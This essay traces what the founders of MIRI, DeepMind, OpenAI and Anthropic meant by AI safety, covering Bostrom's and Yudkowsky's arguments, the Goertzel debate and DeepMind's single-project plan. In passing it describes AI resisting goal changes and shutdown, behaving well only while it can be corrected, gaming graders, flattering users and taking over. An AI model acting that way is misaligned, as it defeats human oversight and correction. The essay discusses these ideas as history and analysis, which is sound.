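# What the founders of the first AGI laboratories meant by safe AI

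## The laboratories, their founders and the dangers they had in mind

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as a person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Between 2000 and 2021, a few people in the United States and Britain founded organisations to build such machines or to work out how anyone could build them without disaster. Nearly all of them spoke of safety, but they had different disasters in mind, and a plan that deals with one may do nothing about another or may make it more likely.

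### Five organisations, 2000 to 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was then twenty, founded the oldest of these organisations, the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, with Brian and Sabine Atkins. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates the founding to 27 July 2000. The institute, which has called itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) since 2013, says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human machines. Within three years Yudkowsky had decided that getting such a machine to share human values was a problem in its own right, and the institute moved most of its research onto it. It never built large AI systems, but had influence through its essays, its annual conference and the people who read and attended them.

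Demis Hassabis, a chess prodigy turned neuroscientist, founded DeepMind in London in 2010. His co-founders were Shane Legg, its chief scientist, and the entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman (DeepMind, 2019). Google bought the company in January 2014 for $600 million, according to *DeepMind and Google*, an article about the struggle over who would run DeepMind. A month before the sale, Facebook had opened its own laboratory and hired Yann LeCun, a New York University professor and a pioneer of neural networks, to lead it.

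OpenAI announced itself on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit research company (OpenAI, 2015). Its co-chairs were Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator. Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google, directed the research, and Greg Brockman, formerly of the payments company Stripe, was chief technology officer. Donors had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend "a tiny fraction" of it in the first few years. Musk left the board in 2018.

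Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei had been OpenAI's vice-president of research, and his sister Daniela its vice-president of safety and policy. At least nine colleagues left with them, according to AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). The $124 million was for research on large systems, which Anthropic (2021) wanted to make "steerable, interpretable, and robust".

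The founders and funders of these laboratories were closely connected. Peter Thiel invested early in DeepMind and later donated to OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Anthropic; six years earlier, Altman had named him as one of five people who might govern OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a reader's compilation of the founders' emails, includes that proposal. So when these people disagreed about safety, it was seldom because they didn't know one another's views.

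### What could go wrong

A machine might have the wrong aims. The control problem is how to get an AI to pursue the aims its makers intend and to accept correction. Researchers now usually call this alignment, a term that, according to MIRI, dates from more than a decade after Yudkowsky began working on the problem.

The best-known statement of this danger is *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. He argued that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, so nobody should count on it becoming kind by itself. Nearly any goal would also give it reasons to stay switched on, stop people from changing the goal and gather resources. A machine that understood its position might behave well only as long as its makers could still correct it, so good behaviour in tests is weak evidence that it is safe. Bostrom's best-known example is an AI that runs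 a factory and has the goal of making as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips, though nobody intended any harm, because its goal has no limit.

The danger depends heavily on how fast AI improves. If it improves gradually, its makers can notice a bad goal in a weak system and fix it before building a strong one. They get no such chance in a hard takeoff, a jump from modest to vastly superhuman ability within days or months. Bostrom thought an explosive rise more likely than a slow one. Readers who doubt that can accept most of his other arguments and still expect the problem to be manageable.

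Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014, calling AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". The following February, Altman wrote on his blog that it was the best thing he had seen on the subject, so both men had read it before they founded OpenAI. The book cannot have influenced the founding of the older organisations in the same way, because DeepMind was already four years old when it came out and Bostrom had drawn on Yudkowsky's work in writing it.

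Misuse is a different danger, in which the AI works as its makers intended but the person directing it has a harmful goal. Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) mentions terrorists, cyber-attackers and governments that use facial recognition and data mining to identify dissidents. Solving the control problem would not protect people from such a government. If anything, it would help the government by making its AI more reliably obedient.

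Another danger is concentration of power, in which whoever owns the most capable AI could dominate everyone else, even if they had no bad intentions at the outset. In September 2017, while OpenAI's founders were negotiating over who should run it, Brockman and Sutskever emailed Musk to warn against setting the company up so that "you could become a dictator if you chose to". Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes the email. Musk had said that he did not want to control the final AGI, but they objected to an arrangement that would leave everyone else depending on him not to change his mind.

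The last danger on the founders' list was a race between developers, in which each laboratory cuts precautions for fear that another will finish first. Bostrom gives the example of a safety mechanism that takes six months to design, install and test, and that nobody can start on until the rest of the AI works. A team two years ahead of its rivals can add the mechanism and keep its lead, but a team six weeks ahead would have to let someone less careful overtake it. The same pressure arises if the safe version of a system performs worse; Bostrom imagines one that runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe version. A race creates risk only because there is some other danger for the precautions to prevent, but it can push even a laboratory that understands that danger to skip them.

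Reducing one of these dangers can increase another, and sharing research is the clearest example. Bostrom reasoned that if every laboratory published its code and methods, they would differ mostly in computing power and data, so more of them would be close to the front. One company would then be less likely to end up with everything, but the leader would also lose its six-month lead. And the more teams there are near the front, the more likely it is that at least one will be willing to go ahead without adequate safeguards.

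The opposite remedy is the single-project plan, the idea that AGI is safest if one careful team builds it well ahead of any rival. Such a team would have time to stop and test. But its leaders would also hold the kind of power that Brockman and Sutskever did not want Musk to have, and outsiders would have to trust that the team was being careful.

Bostrom was not sure that sharing spreads power. If methods are free and computers are scarce, influence goes to those who can buy computers, namely governments and the already rich. If computers are plentiful and only one idea is missing, free methods raise the odds that some small unknown group supplies it and wins. He called this analysis preliminary, and it rests on reasoning about incentives, without measurements. One would have to find out case by case how much a publication narrows a lead.

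### "Open" and "control"

Both words caused confusion among the founders, because each covers several things that can come apart.

Bostrom used "openness" mainly to mean releasing source code promptly and publishing algorithms and ideas freely, but he noted that a laboratory can be open about some things and closed about others. Viktoriya Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with the risks of powerful technology, took up this point in *Clopen AI* (2016), asking which aspects of AI research should be open and which closed. Four senses of openness matter for the laboratories.

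In open research, a laboratory publishes its papers, methods and perhaps its code. OpenAI leaned towards this in 2015, when it said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Competent rivals gain most from open research, since they have the staff and computers to use what is published.

A laboratory can also release a trained model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and alter it, including by training away any restraints its makers built in, and the makers cannot recall it. Open weights have divided opinion along the same lines. Open models could both let malicious people do harm and spread power more evenly through the industry. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, lists both possibilities among the disputed questions.

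Millions of people may use a chatbot while its owner keeps the weights, sets the rules and can cut anyone off. This control makes the owner better able to deal with malicious users, but it also means that wide access to the product does not reduce the owner's power.

Finally, "open" can mean that everyone shares in the benefits, such as cheaper goods or new medicines, whether or not anyone outside the laboratory sees how the AI works. On an early mission page, OpenAI, which then had a staff of 60, promised to make AGI's benefits "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". A laboratory could keep that promise without publishing anything, but someone would still have to be in charge of distributing the benefits.

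"Control" has two senses, and confusing them does damage. It can mean steering the machine, which is the subject of the control problem, or it can mean authority over how people build, release and use AGI. Bostrom distinguished the control problem from a "political problem", that of getting whoever holds such AI to use it for the common good. Hassabis spent 2013 negotiating a sale to Google that would bring in money and computing power without loss of control, which here meant authority over a company and its work. The "absolute control" that Brockman and Sutskever thought mattered too much to Musk was also authority of this kind. Neither dispute concerned whether a machine would follow instructions. The two problems are separate, since a tyrant could own a perfectly obedient AGI, and a wise and accountable board could be in charge of one that nobody is able to steer.

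### The evidence and who selected it

The record for OpenAI is unusually rich because Musk sued the company in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its founding mission. Within about a week, OpenAI responded with a blog post that used Musk's own emails to show that he had backed a turn to profit (Fortune, 2024). More of the correspondence became public through the court case and a second OpenAI post that December. At the 2026 trial, the parties put emails, diary entries and text messages into evidence, some of them embarrassing enough to inspire parody songs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

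Letters written at the time, by people who did not expect strangers to read them, are better evidence of what someone believed than anything said afterwards. But lawyers and press offices chose these letters for a case about money and promises, so many pages cover salaries, share structures and board seats. Only one paragraph, by Sutskever, deals with hard takeoff. This does not show that the founders seldom discussed the control problem, because neither side in a suit over a charity's assets had much reason to produce those conversations.

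The two sides also quoted different parts of the same documents. Musk's lawyers quoted him as insisting that OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) prints more of the notes from that call, held in September 2017, and in them the phrase is part of a question about how to move from a non-profit to something philanthropic that is also a corporation. The longer text clearly favours OpenAI on this point, but OpenAI also chose what to include, and its extract from Brockman's private journal for 6 November 2017 has an omission mark in the middle. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had also read entries from the journal and wrote that they "suggest Brockman intended to deceive". According to The Next Web, OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk's side had cherry-picked them from hundreds of pages of private reflection.

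On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. The judge agreed and dismissed the claims. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that the jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken faith with its non-profit origins. OpenAI's web page about Musk gives a different impression, crediting the jury with "carefully weighing all the evidence" without mentioning the time limit.

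Public documents also need careful reading. Musk told Altman three days before the launch that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent", so the founding announcement is partly a recruiting advertisement. Its wording has since changed. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reposted the original text on launch day, including the statement that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words a day later. On OpenAI's site the sentence now ends at "as possible", without "safely", which makes the founders' commitment look more sweeping than the one they published.

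Founders' statements about their rivals are even weaker evidence. Musk wrote of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" in a 2016 email urging higher pay offers so that OpenAI would not lose to DeepMind. That makes the line poor evidence of DeepMind's philosophy, though it is good evidence of what frightened Musk at the time.

For the older organisations, much more depends on memory. MIRI, which now expects human extinction by default and wants AI development to stop, wrote the history of its own first years, and it describes Yudkowsky's change of mind in terms that did not exist at the time. The fullest account of DeepMind is *The Infinity Machine* by the journalist Mallaby (2026), who spoke with Hassabis for more than thirty hours. Mallaby also drew on people with reason to disagree, including Sutskever and Suleyman, who was by then estranged from his co-founder Hassabis. Still,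 the book is about Hassabis and depended on his cooperation, and he was recalling the sale of his company more than ten years later, while running AI research for the buyer.

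## The Singularity Institute: solve the design problem before building

The Singularity Institute wanted to work out the design of a safe mind before anyone built a powerful one. Its founder, Yudkowsky, had earlier believed that a powerful enough self-improving machine would turn out well without further help. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he traced this belief to "one hell of a huge philosophical blunder about how morality worked", which he made at sixteen. He did not admit the problem until he was twenty, which was also his age when the institute opened. By June 2001 he had published a nearly book-length work on the problem.

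In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" for machines that benefit people and don't harm them, however far they advance beyond their makers. He divided the job of building them into content, acquisition and structure. Content means getting an AI to make a particular decision correctly, and acquisition means getting it to learn such decisions. Structure is what makes the AI want to learn them, and he thought only this part was unique to Friendly AI. A designer who gets the structure right can get some of the content wrong, because the AI will want to fix the mistakes. He therefore considered lists of rules for machines nearly useless.

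Yudkowsky also told designers to be conservative in the way bridge engineers are. Someone forecasting a toll bridge's revenue should assume half the expected traffic, but someone building the bridge should assume ten times the expected traffic, mostly heavy trucks. For AI, that meant assuming that a hard takeoff would take "weeks or hours", that nobody could read the AI's thoughts, and that there would be no chance to recover from a serious error in the first version. These assumptions were safety margins, but he also wrote that a very rapid takeoff was the most likely course.

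Yudkowsky was nonetheless optimistic in the 2001 text, where he hoped people would look back and find they had solved the problem easily, with room to spare. By 2004 he was comparing Friendly AI with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species". He wrote that somebody could do that by finding a few techniques that work and combining them without understanding why they work. He argued that faster computers made this easier every year but didn't help make AI Friendly.

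### Why a good owner would not be enough

The fullest version of the argument is Yudkowsky (2008), a chapter on AI in an Oxford University Press book about global catastrophes. Humans evolved with no powerful intelligences around them except other humans, so they predict other minds by imagining themselves in their place. This fails for AI because two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia. An AI's intelligence determines what it could do, but predicting what it will do also requires knowing its motives. In the draft, Yudkowsky (2006) called ignoring motives the Giant Cheesecake Fallacy, after the argument that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes because a superintelligence could make cheesecakes the size of cities. He said pessimists make the same mistake when they conclude from an AI's ability to wipe out humanity that it would.

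The danger is more than a possibility because most goals take no account of people. Yudkowsky's main example was Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to train machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then reward them for making people happy. Many different concepts fit the same training examples. While the machine is weak, it can get smiles only by doing things people like, so it appears to work. A superintelligence might find that tiny molecular smiley faces satisfy the concept it learned, and fill the galaxy with them. Yudkowsky compared this to a story, which he said might be apocryphal, about an army neural network that was supposed to spot tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones.

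In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had confused one type of neural network with reinforcement learning, a general framework that separates a machine's motives from its means. The correction is fair, but Yudkowsky's worry applies to any goal that a machine learns from examples.

Correcting a bad goal later may also be impossible. An AI that can rewrite its own code could change its goals, but would ordinarily have no reason to. Yudkowsky said he would refuse a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. An AI would ordinarily judge a change to its goals in the same way, by the goals it already has, even if they are bad. If it is also improving itself, its makers may soon be too weak to overrule it.

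His model for how suddenly this could happen was the first nuclear reactor, which physicists built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking uranium and graphite in layers. The pile could not sustain a reaction until layer 57, when each fission began to set off slightly more than one other. Yudkowsky thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold, and compared an average of 0.9994 further improvements per improvement with an average of 1.0006. At the lower average, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all before the process dies out, while at the higher one the total grows without limit. The arithmetic is correct and shows how steady work can produce a jump, but it doesn't establish whether AI research has such a threshold. Yudkowsky debated the question online in late 2008 with the economist Robin Hanson, who was sceptical. The exchange and its sequels fill a book of more than 700 pages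 without settling it.

If the argument holds, safety depends on the design, and the owner's character makes no difference until somebody knows how to set an AI's goals. When people asked Yudkowsky what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he answered that the solar system would fill up with tiny copies of the Qur'an. He said that well-meaning university researchers with venture capital would fill it with something else, but everyone would still die, and the researchers were much more likely to build an AI first.

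Having more owners does not make AI safer either. Under the 2001 list of conservative assumptions, one unfriendly AI, "possibly among millions", could do severe damage to humanity. Each additional builder adds another chance of that happening, a concern that critics of OpenAI's founding later raised.

In a 2004 paper, Yudkowsky proposed a goal for AI, should somebody learn how to set one. He called it coherent extrapolated volition, meaning "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", were more the people we would like to be and had grown up further together. In his example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box B would follow his volition, though not his decision. The AI would work out the volition of all of humanity and act where the results agreed. It would weigh how strong and clear people's preferences were as well as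 how many people held them, so a strong, clear preference among 10 per cent might outweigh a weak, muddled one among 60 per cent. It would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, and if its predictions became too chaotic, it would stop and call a programmer. Yudkowsky revised some of these rules while writing the paper and left both versions in.

Yudkowsky intended the scheme partly to answer who should have the authority to decide what an AI does. He called AI programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no bigger vote than anyone else, and argued that if every careful project gave its AI the same task, people would have less reason to fight over who finished first. He conceded that the programmers would still be the ones choosing to hand the decision to humanity. The scheme also puts a single machine with almost unlimited physical power above everybody. Yudkowsky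 had defended that in 2001 by saying that humans abuse power because they evolved to, and that an AI need not have the same tendency. The protection against tyranny is therefore only as good as the solution to the control problem, because nobody could overrule the machine if its design were wrong.

### Goertzel's objection

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, was an early admirer. He is quoted at the front of *Creating Friendly AI* calling it the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years. In 2008 the institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI, and he took the title of director of research at the institute. The organisation most worried about building AGI without a safe design was therefore helping to fund an attempt to do so. The arrangement declined after a change of leadership. In 2010, many people sympathetic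 to the institute commented on Goertzel's blog that they hoped OpenCog would fail before it killed everyone.

Goertzel (2010) replied to the institute in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. The Scary Idea was that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for this, so he put one together himself from four premises.

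The first premise was that a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly. Goertzel found that plausible. The second was that human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon lose all respect for them. He thought they were fairly robust, because they had already changed a great deal over history. The third was that a hard takeoff is fairly likely. He allowed that one could happen, but only after an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent human, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. The last was that a takeoff from anything short of a provably friendly design would probably be fatal. He had no strong view on that, because it would depend on features of AGI that only experiments could reveal. Like others who feared misuse first, he worried more about "nasty humans taking early-stage AGIs" and using them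 for destruction.

Goertzel also doubted that the remedy was possible, because a proof about a computer holds in the real world only if the physics behind it is right, and because "safety" is too vague to write down as a theorem. He thought his own design, GOLEM, might be provably safe, but it would need an impractical amount of computing, and he suspected that any intelligence efficient enough to build would be partly unpredictable.

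Yudkowsky partly answered this in the 2008 chapter. Engineers already prove that chips with 155 million transistors are correct, using software to check every step, and an AI might verify changes to its own code in the same way. That could keep a goal stable, but it doesn't address Goertzel's complaint that nobody knows how to state the goal.

Goertzel proposed to build simple AGIs first, such as artificial toddlers, video game characters and robot maids, and to study their ethics along with their thinking. Once experiments had led to a theory, humanity could decide whether to go on, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. Waiting for a proof would also do harm, he said, since people die every day of diseases that AGI might cure.

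Some of the institute's sympathisers answered that Goertzel had misunderstood the point about fragile values. They worried less that nearly human values would drift than that programmers would underestimate how hard it is to build even roughly human values into a machine, and would settle for a crude substitute. Luke Muehlhauser, who by then ran the institute, debated Goertzel in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), which opens with what they agreed on, including that humanity was on a risky course anyway. One reader could not see how Goertzel could accept that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion might destroy everything people value and remain so calm about his own project. Goertzel's 2010 essay contains an answer, that showing something is possible is very different from showing it is likely.

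I think the two sides differed most over whether lessons from a weak system still hold for a strong one.

Yudkowsky had warned that an AI could behave well throughout its development and fail once it became smarter than its programmers. If so, researchers would learn little about such an AI by studying artificial toddlers. Goertzel's plan depended on weak AIs resembling strong ones, or at least on a long series of systems in between. The institute's plan had the opposite difficulty, which Shane Legg of DeepMind called a chicken-and-egg problem, because it meant making something safe before knowing how it would work.

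Yudkowsky took seriously the objection that it was too early for theory. He replied that mastering a field takes about ten years, so people had to start training long before anyone needed them, and that being unable to manage a risk doesn't make it go away. He didn't want a crash programme either, because he expected that if a foundation offered a hundred million dollars, a thousand scientists would rewrite their grant proposals and produce a mess of false solutions.

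### From theorems to a treaty

The institute did mathematics instead. Edge's short profile *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky* describes the central aim as a decision theory for agents that keep the same preferences when they rewrite their own code.

The institute soon ran into an obstacle in Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955. Suppose an AI will replace itself only with a successor that it can prove safe. The successor will act on its own proofs, so the first AI has to establish that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" only for statements that it can already prove. The AI therefore cannot prove in general that a successor using the same system will prove only true statements. It can prove this of a successor that uses a weaker system, but then every generation uses a weaker system than the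 last. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty in 2013, along with some partial ways round it. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues found a method, logical induction, for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It is the institute's best-known result, though the method is far too slow to use.

There was less progress on the problem that had bothered Yudkowsky at twenty, when he noticed that a machine with a fixed goal won't let anyone change that goal. In 2015 he, Nate Soares and two colleagues looked for a goal that would make an agent let people switch it off but not try to bring this about. None of the goals they considered met all their requirements.

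The large laboratories were building neural networks, and none of this work covered how to train one. At the end of 2020 the institute told its supporters that its main newer line of research had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research.

Yudkowsky and Soares made the public case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, so nobody chooses what it ends up wanting. Natural selection shaped humans to leave descendants, yet humans invented contraception. An AI could likewise understand what its makers intended without wanting it. In their view, it would acquire strange preferences that it could satisfy better without people, and it would win the resulting conflict because it was smarter. On the book's website,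 *Won’t AIs inevitably be cold and logical* adds that the brain proves ordinary matter can produce intelligence, and that people wrongly expected machines never to master chess, pictures or conversation.

The authors want an international ban on building more powerful AI. This is a large change for Yudkowsky, who said in the 2008 chapter that he would not argue for restricting supercomputers. He thought then that people lacked the knowledge to build AI, and that everyone's wristwatch already contained the necessary hardware. The strongest systems have since needed enormous data centres, which governments can find and count.

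Critics dispute different steps of the argument. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, a review in The Argument, readily accepts that a much smarter being would win, citing how easily parents outplan their children. The philosopher Will MacAskill objects that imperfect training need not produce catastrophic goals, and that developers can examine and retrain an AI in ways that had no equivalent in human evolution. Clara Collier writes in the magazine *Asterisk* that the claim that humanity gets only one chance still depends on a sudden leap in AI ability, which the book hardly defends.

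### The premises and the systems people built

Yudkowsky was most clearly right that people would build powerful AI without understanding it. He described researchers accumulating algorithms that worked without deeply understanding the whole, and using computing power in place of insight, which is a good description of modern AI development. But he had also compared early faith in layered neural networks to alchemy. Those networks were trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network to reduce its errors, and today's systems are very large networks trained the same way.

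His point about learning goals from examples has also held up. Models trained by reinforcement often exploit flaws in whatever grades them, for instance by writing code that passes the tests without doing the job. Hibbard had revised his proposal in 2004 so that human approval would train the machine's sense of happiness, which would then train its behaviour. Laboratories now do something similar with chatbots, using people's ratings to train a reward model that then trains the chatbot. These chatbots sometimes flatter their users, which is a mild case of what Yudkowsky predicted. They are also useful to many people, which his smiley-face example wouldn't lead one to expect, although his prediction was about superintelligence.

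The picture of a mind drawn at random from a vast space has fared worse. A language model is trained on a huge amount of human writing, and it can explain why nobody wants a galaxy of smiley faces. Goertzel's guess that machines would pick up human values informally, without anyone defining them, was closer to what happened than the plan to specify an extrapolation of everyone's wishes. In the terms used in 2001, content and acquisition have gone well. Structure, or whether the AI's goals lead it to act on what it has learned, remains an open problem. The model's knowledge of human values also makes structure harder to check, because a model that can predict which answer people hope for can give that answer whatever its goals are.

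There has been no hard takeoff so far. AI abilities have grown over years, through many models that people could test and correct, much as Goertzel expected. But this happened mostly while humans did the research, so it is weak evidence of what will happen once AIs do it. Yudkowsky's warning about a first try can also apply to gradual progress, because some system will still be the first that people cannot correct against its will. Its makers will have practised on weaker systems, but that practice will help only if the new system fails in ways that the weaker ones did.

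## DeepMind: one careful team ahead of all others

DeepMind's founders took the Singularity Institute's worry seriously but concluded that they should build AGI first and build it carefully. Shane Legg, the company's first chief scientist, had ties to both sides of the argument between Yudkowsky and Goertzel. He had worked for Goertzel and suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" to him in 2002, and he had won a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch. In 2011, a year after DeepMind opened, he answered a few written questions about the risks of AI.

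In 2011, Legg gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no war or other disaster intervened. The 22 years between the last two dates left plenty of room for AGI to come late. He told TIME in 2023 that he had settled on 2028 more than twenty years earlier, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, thought the date crazy until 2023, when both moved their own estimates close to it. On Google DeepMind's podcast *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg* (2025), he still gave even odds for 2028.

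Legg's shorter-term forecast was also fairly accurate. At the end of 2011 he expected that within eight years there would be an impressive "proto-AGI" that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came close in 2022, two or three years late. It was a single network that could caption pictures, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it couldn't process sound.

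He was much less sure about the danger. Asked how likely badly made AI was to cause human extinction, he said that humans would probably go extinct eventually, but that extinction within a year of human-level AI was very different from extinction a million years after it. For the first year, he answered "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and added that he didn't think anybody had a good estimate. He still called AI his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen.

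Legg thought people paid too little attention to the risk from AGI, but he also worried that by the time mainstream researchers took it seriously, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

Legg gave his chicken-and-egg reply when asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build it. He said nobody yet agreed on what intelligence was or how to measure it, let alone how a human-level AI would work. He thought some theory would help, but he expected abstract analysis without a concrete understanding of AGI to be "very shaky". Understanding a design is different from building it, and the institute roughly hoped that researchers could study a whole class of designs, find the safe ones and build only those. But in 2011 nobody knew which class to study, and the neural networks that later became dominant look little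 like the agents in the institute's theorems.

Legg also doubted that the first human-level machine would become far more intelligent by itself. He thought the people who understood it would more likely scale it up well beyond human ability, and that it would begin improving itself only after that. Progress might then be very fast, or it might stall because extra computing power brought less and less extra intelligence. This matters for DeepMind's plan because people who do the scaling can also decide to stop, whereas the hard takeoff that Yudkowsky expected would leave hardly any time to decide.

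### The single project

Hassabis and Legg met in 2009, when both were researchers at University College London. The biographer Mallaby told Mounk, in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*, that they met at a lecture on safety. Hassabis described his plan for AGI in pieces, to Mallaby and in interviews, but its outline is clear enough. He wanted to gather the best AI researchers into one team, so that no rival would be close behind. The team would build increasingly general systems, and when these approached human level, it would withdraw to a secluded research centre and work only on getting the last stage right.

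Mallaby traces the picture to the Manhattan Project's hidden town in New Mexico and to *Ender's Game*, a novel in which the military trains a gifted boy on a remote space station to win a war against aliens. Hassabis strongly identified with the boy.

Hassabis gave more detail on *DeepMind: The Podcast* in March 2022, when the mathematician Hannah Fry asked whether DeepMind had a responsibility to pause at any point. "Potentially," he said. He imagined that developers might stop pushing for better performance as AI neared a "gray zone" just short of AGI. The world's best scientists would then assemble like the Avengers, take the systems apart and perhaps prove things about them mathematically. It was unclear whether he meant that DeepMind would stop or that everybody would.

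The plan still aims for proof, as the Singularity Institute did, but only near the end, when there is a real system to examine. This is a reasonable answer to Legg's chicken and egg issue if the team has enough time, which its lead is supposed to provide. With no rival near, there is also no race, and malicious people can't use the work as long as it stays private. However, the plan would make power more concentrated.

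### What would have to be true

This plan works only if the team keeps its lead and recognises when to slow down, its leaders deserve trust, and its methods stay secret.

DeepMind's competitors thought it was ahead. According to *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Musk told his OpenAI colleagues in February 2016 that DeepMind's chance of building a real thinking machine would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years, though it might not pass 50. But around 2019 DeepMind underestimated how much AI would improve just from training bigger networks on more data. Hassabis and his colleagues had disparaged OpenAI's staff as engineers with brute force and no intelligence, but OpenAI overtook DeepMind.

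OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Mallaby writes that it rushed the release because of a false rumour that Anthropic was about to launch something similar. Five months later, Hassabis told Mallaby, "This is wartime." Fortune (2026) reported that by April 2026 Hassabis was saying "We're only one actor in this now" and counting five or six other leaders as well as the Chinese laboratories.

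The rumour was false, but in the same 2016 email Musk wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". A company that follows this rule will speed up whenever it can't see what its rivals have, so a project that hides its progress in order to work slowly could make everyone else hurry. Mallaby leans towards the view that a race was bound to happen. That may be too strong, since hostile governments have agreed limits on nuclear weapons, but no laboratory could have produced such an agreement just by being good at research.

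DeepMind was never very secretive. It published papers, which helped it hire scientists, and those scientists could leave and take what they knew with them. In a 2015 meeting at SpaceX, its founders explained their plans to Musk, who helped start OpenAI later that year. Soviet spies got the design of the atomic bomb even though the US Army guarded the Manhattan Project's secrets.

As for trust, Mallaby calls Hassabis "by far the most relatable, normal, and reassuring figure in the field". Mallaby knows him well, but his book depended on Hassabis's cooperation. A bigger problem is that Hassabis's character stopped being decisive when Google bought the company in 2014. Years of talks about giving outsiders a say over AGI failed. Even a founder who kept full control would retire one day, and the plan would then depend on his successor.

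Legg's own account of AGI makes it doubtful that anyone would recognise the moment to slow down. On the 2025 podcast he said AGI would come in levels. "Minimal AGI" can do the kinds of mental work that people typically can. "Full AGI" can also match the most extraordinary human achievements, and superintelligence is beyond that. Progress towards even the lowest level is uneven. Legg pointed out that AI systems at the time spoke roughly 150 languages, yet got confused about which of two cars in a picture was bigger if one was further away.

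Legg's test for minimal AGI has two stages. A system first attempts a large battery of tasks for which researchers know how well people typically do. If it fails none of them, a team spends a month or two looking inside it and searching for any ordinary mental task it can't do. This seems a good way to establish that AGI has arrived, but Hassabis's plan needs an earlier signal. A system could also be dangerous before it can pass the test. Fry gave the example of an AI that becomes good at chemical engineering before it becomes good at ethics.

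By 2026 there were many signs that AGI might be close. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased research version of the company's model Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for more than 150 years. In May, Hassabis said that humanity was standing in the "foothills of the singularity" and that AGI could be four years away or less, as Axios' *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported. That sounds a lot like the grey zone, but nobody has brought together the proposed team of "Avengers". In September OpenAI was still promising to work for international agreement on "when and how development should slow or stop".

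Hassabis still favours a single project to build AGI, but he now wants countries to run it, through something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, for the last few years of the work. With an international body in charge, it would matter less whether one company's leaders deserve trust. But rival governments would have to cooperate, and Hassabis is not hopeful about that. In Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025), he said that rules for AI work only if most nations accept them, and that getting them to agree was becoming harder.

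### Musk's charge and de Freitas's reply

Hassabis saw keeping one careful team ahead of all others as a precaution, but Musk saw it as a bid for power. In an email of 22 February 2016, Musk complained of DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy" and wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress".

Musk's evidence for a sinister purpose was thin. Mallaby reports that Musk called Hassabis an evil genius because Hassabis had once worked on a computer game called *Evil Genius*. Musk had also tried to buy DeepMind himself in early 2014, so he may have objected less to one mind being in control when he expected that mind to be his own.

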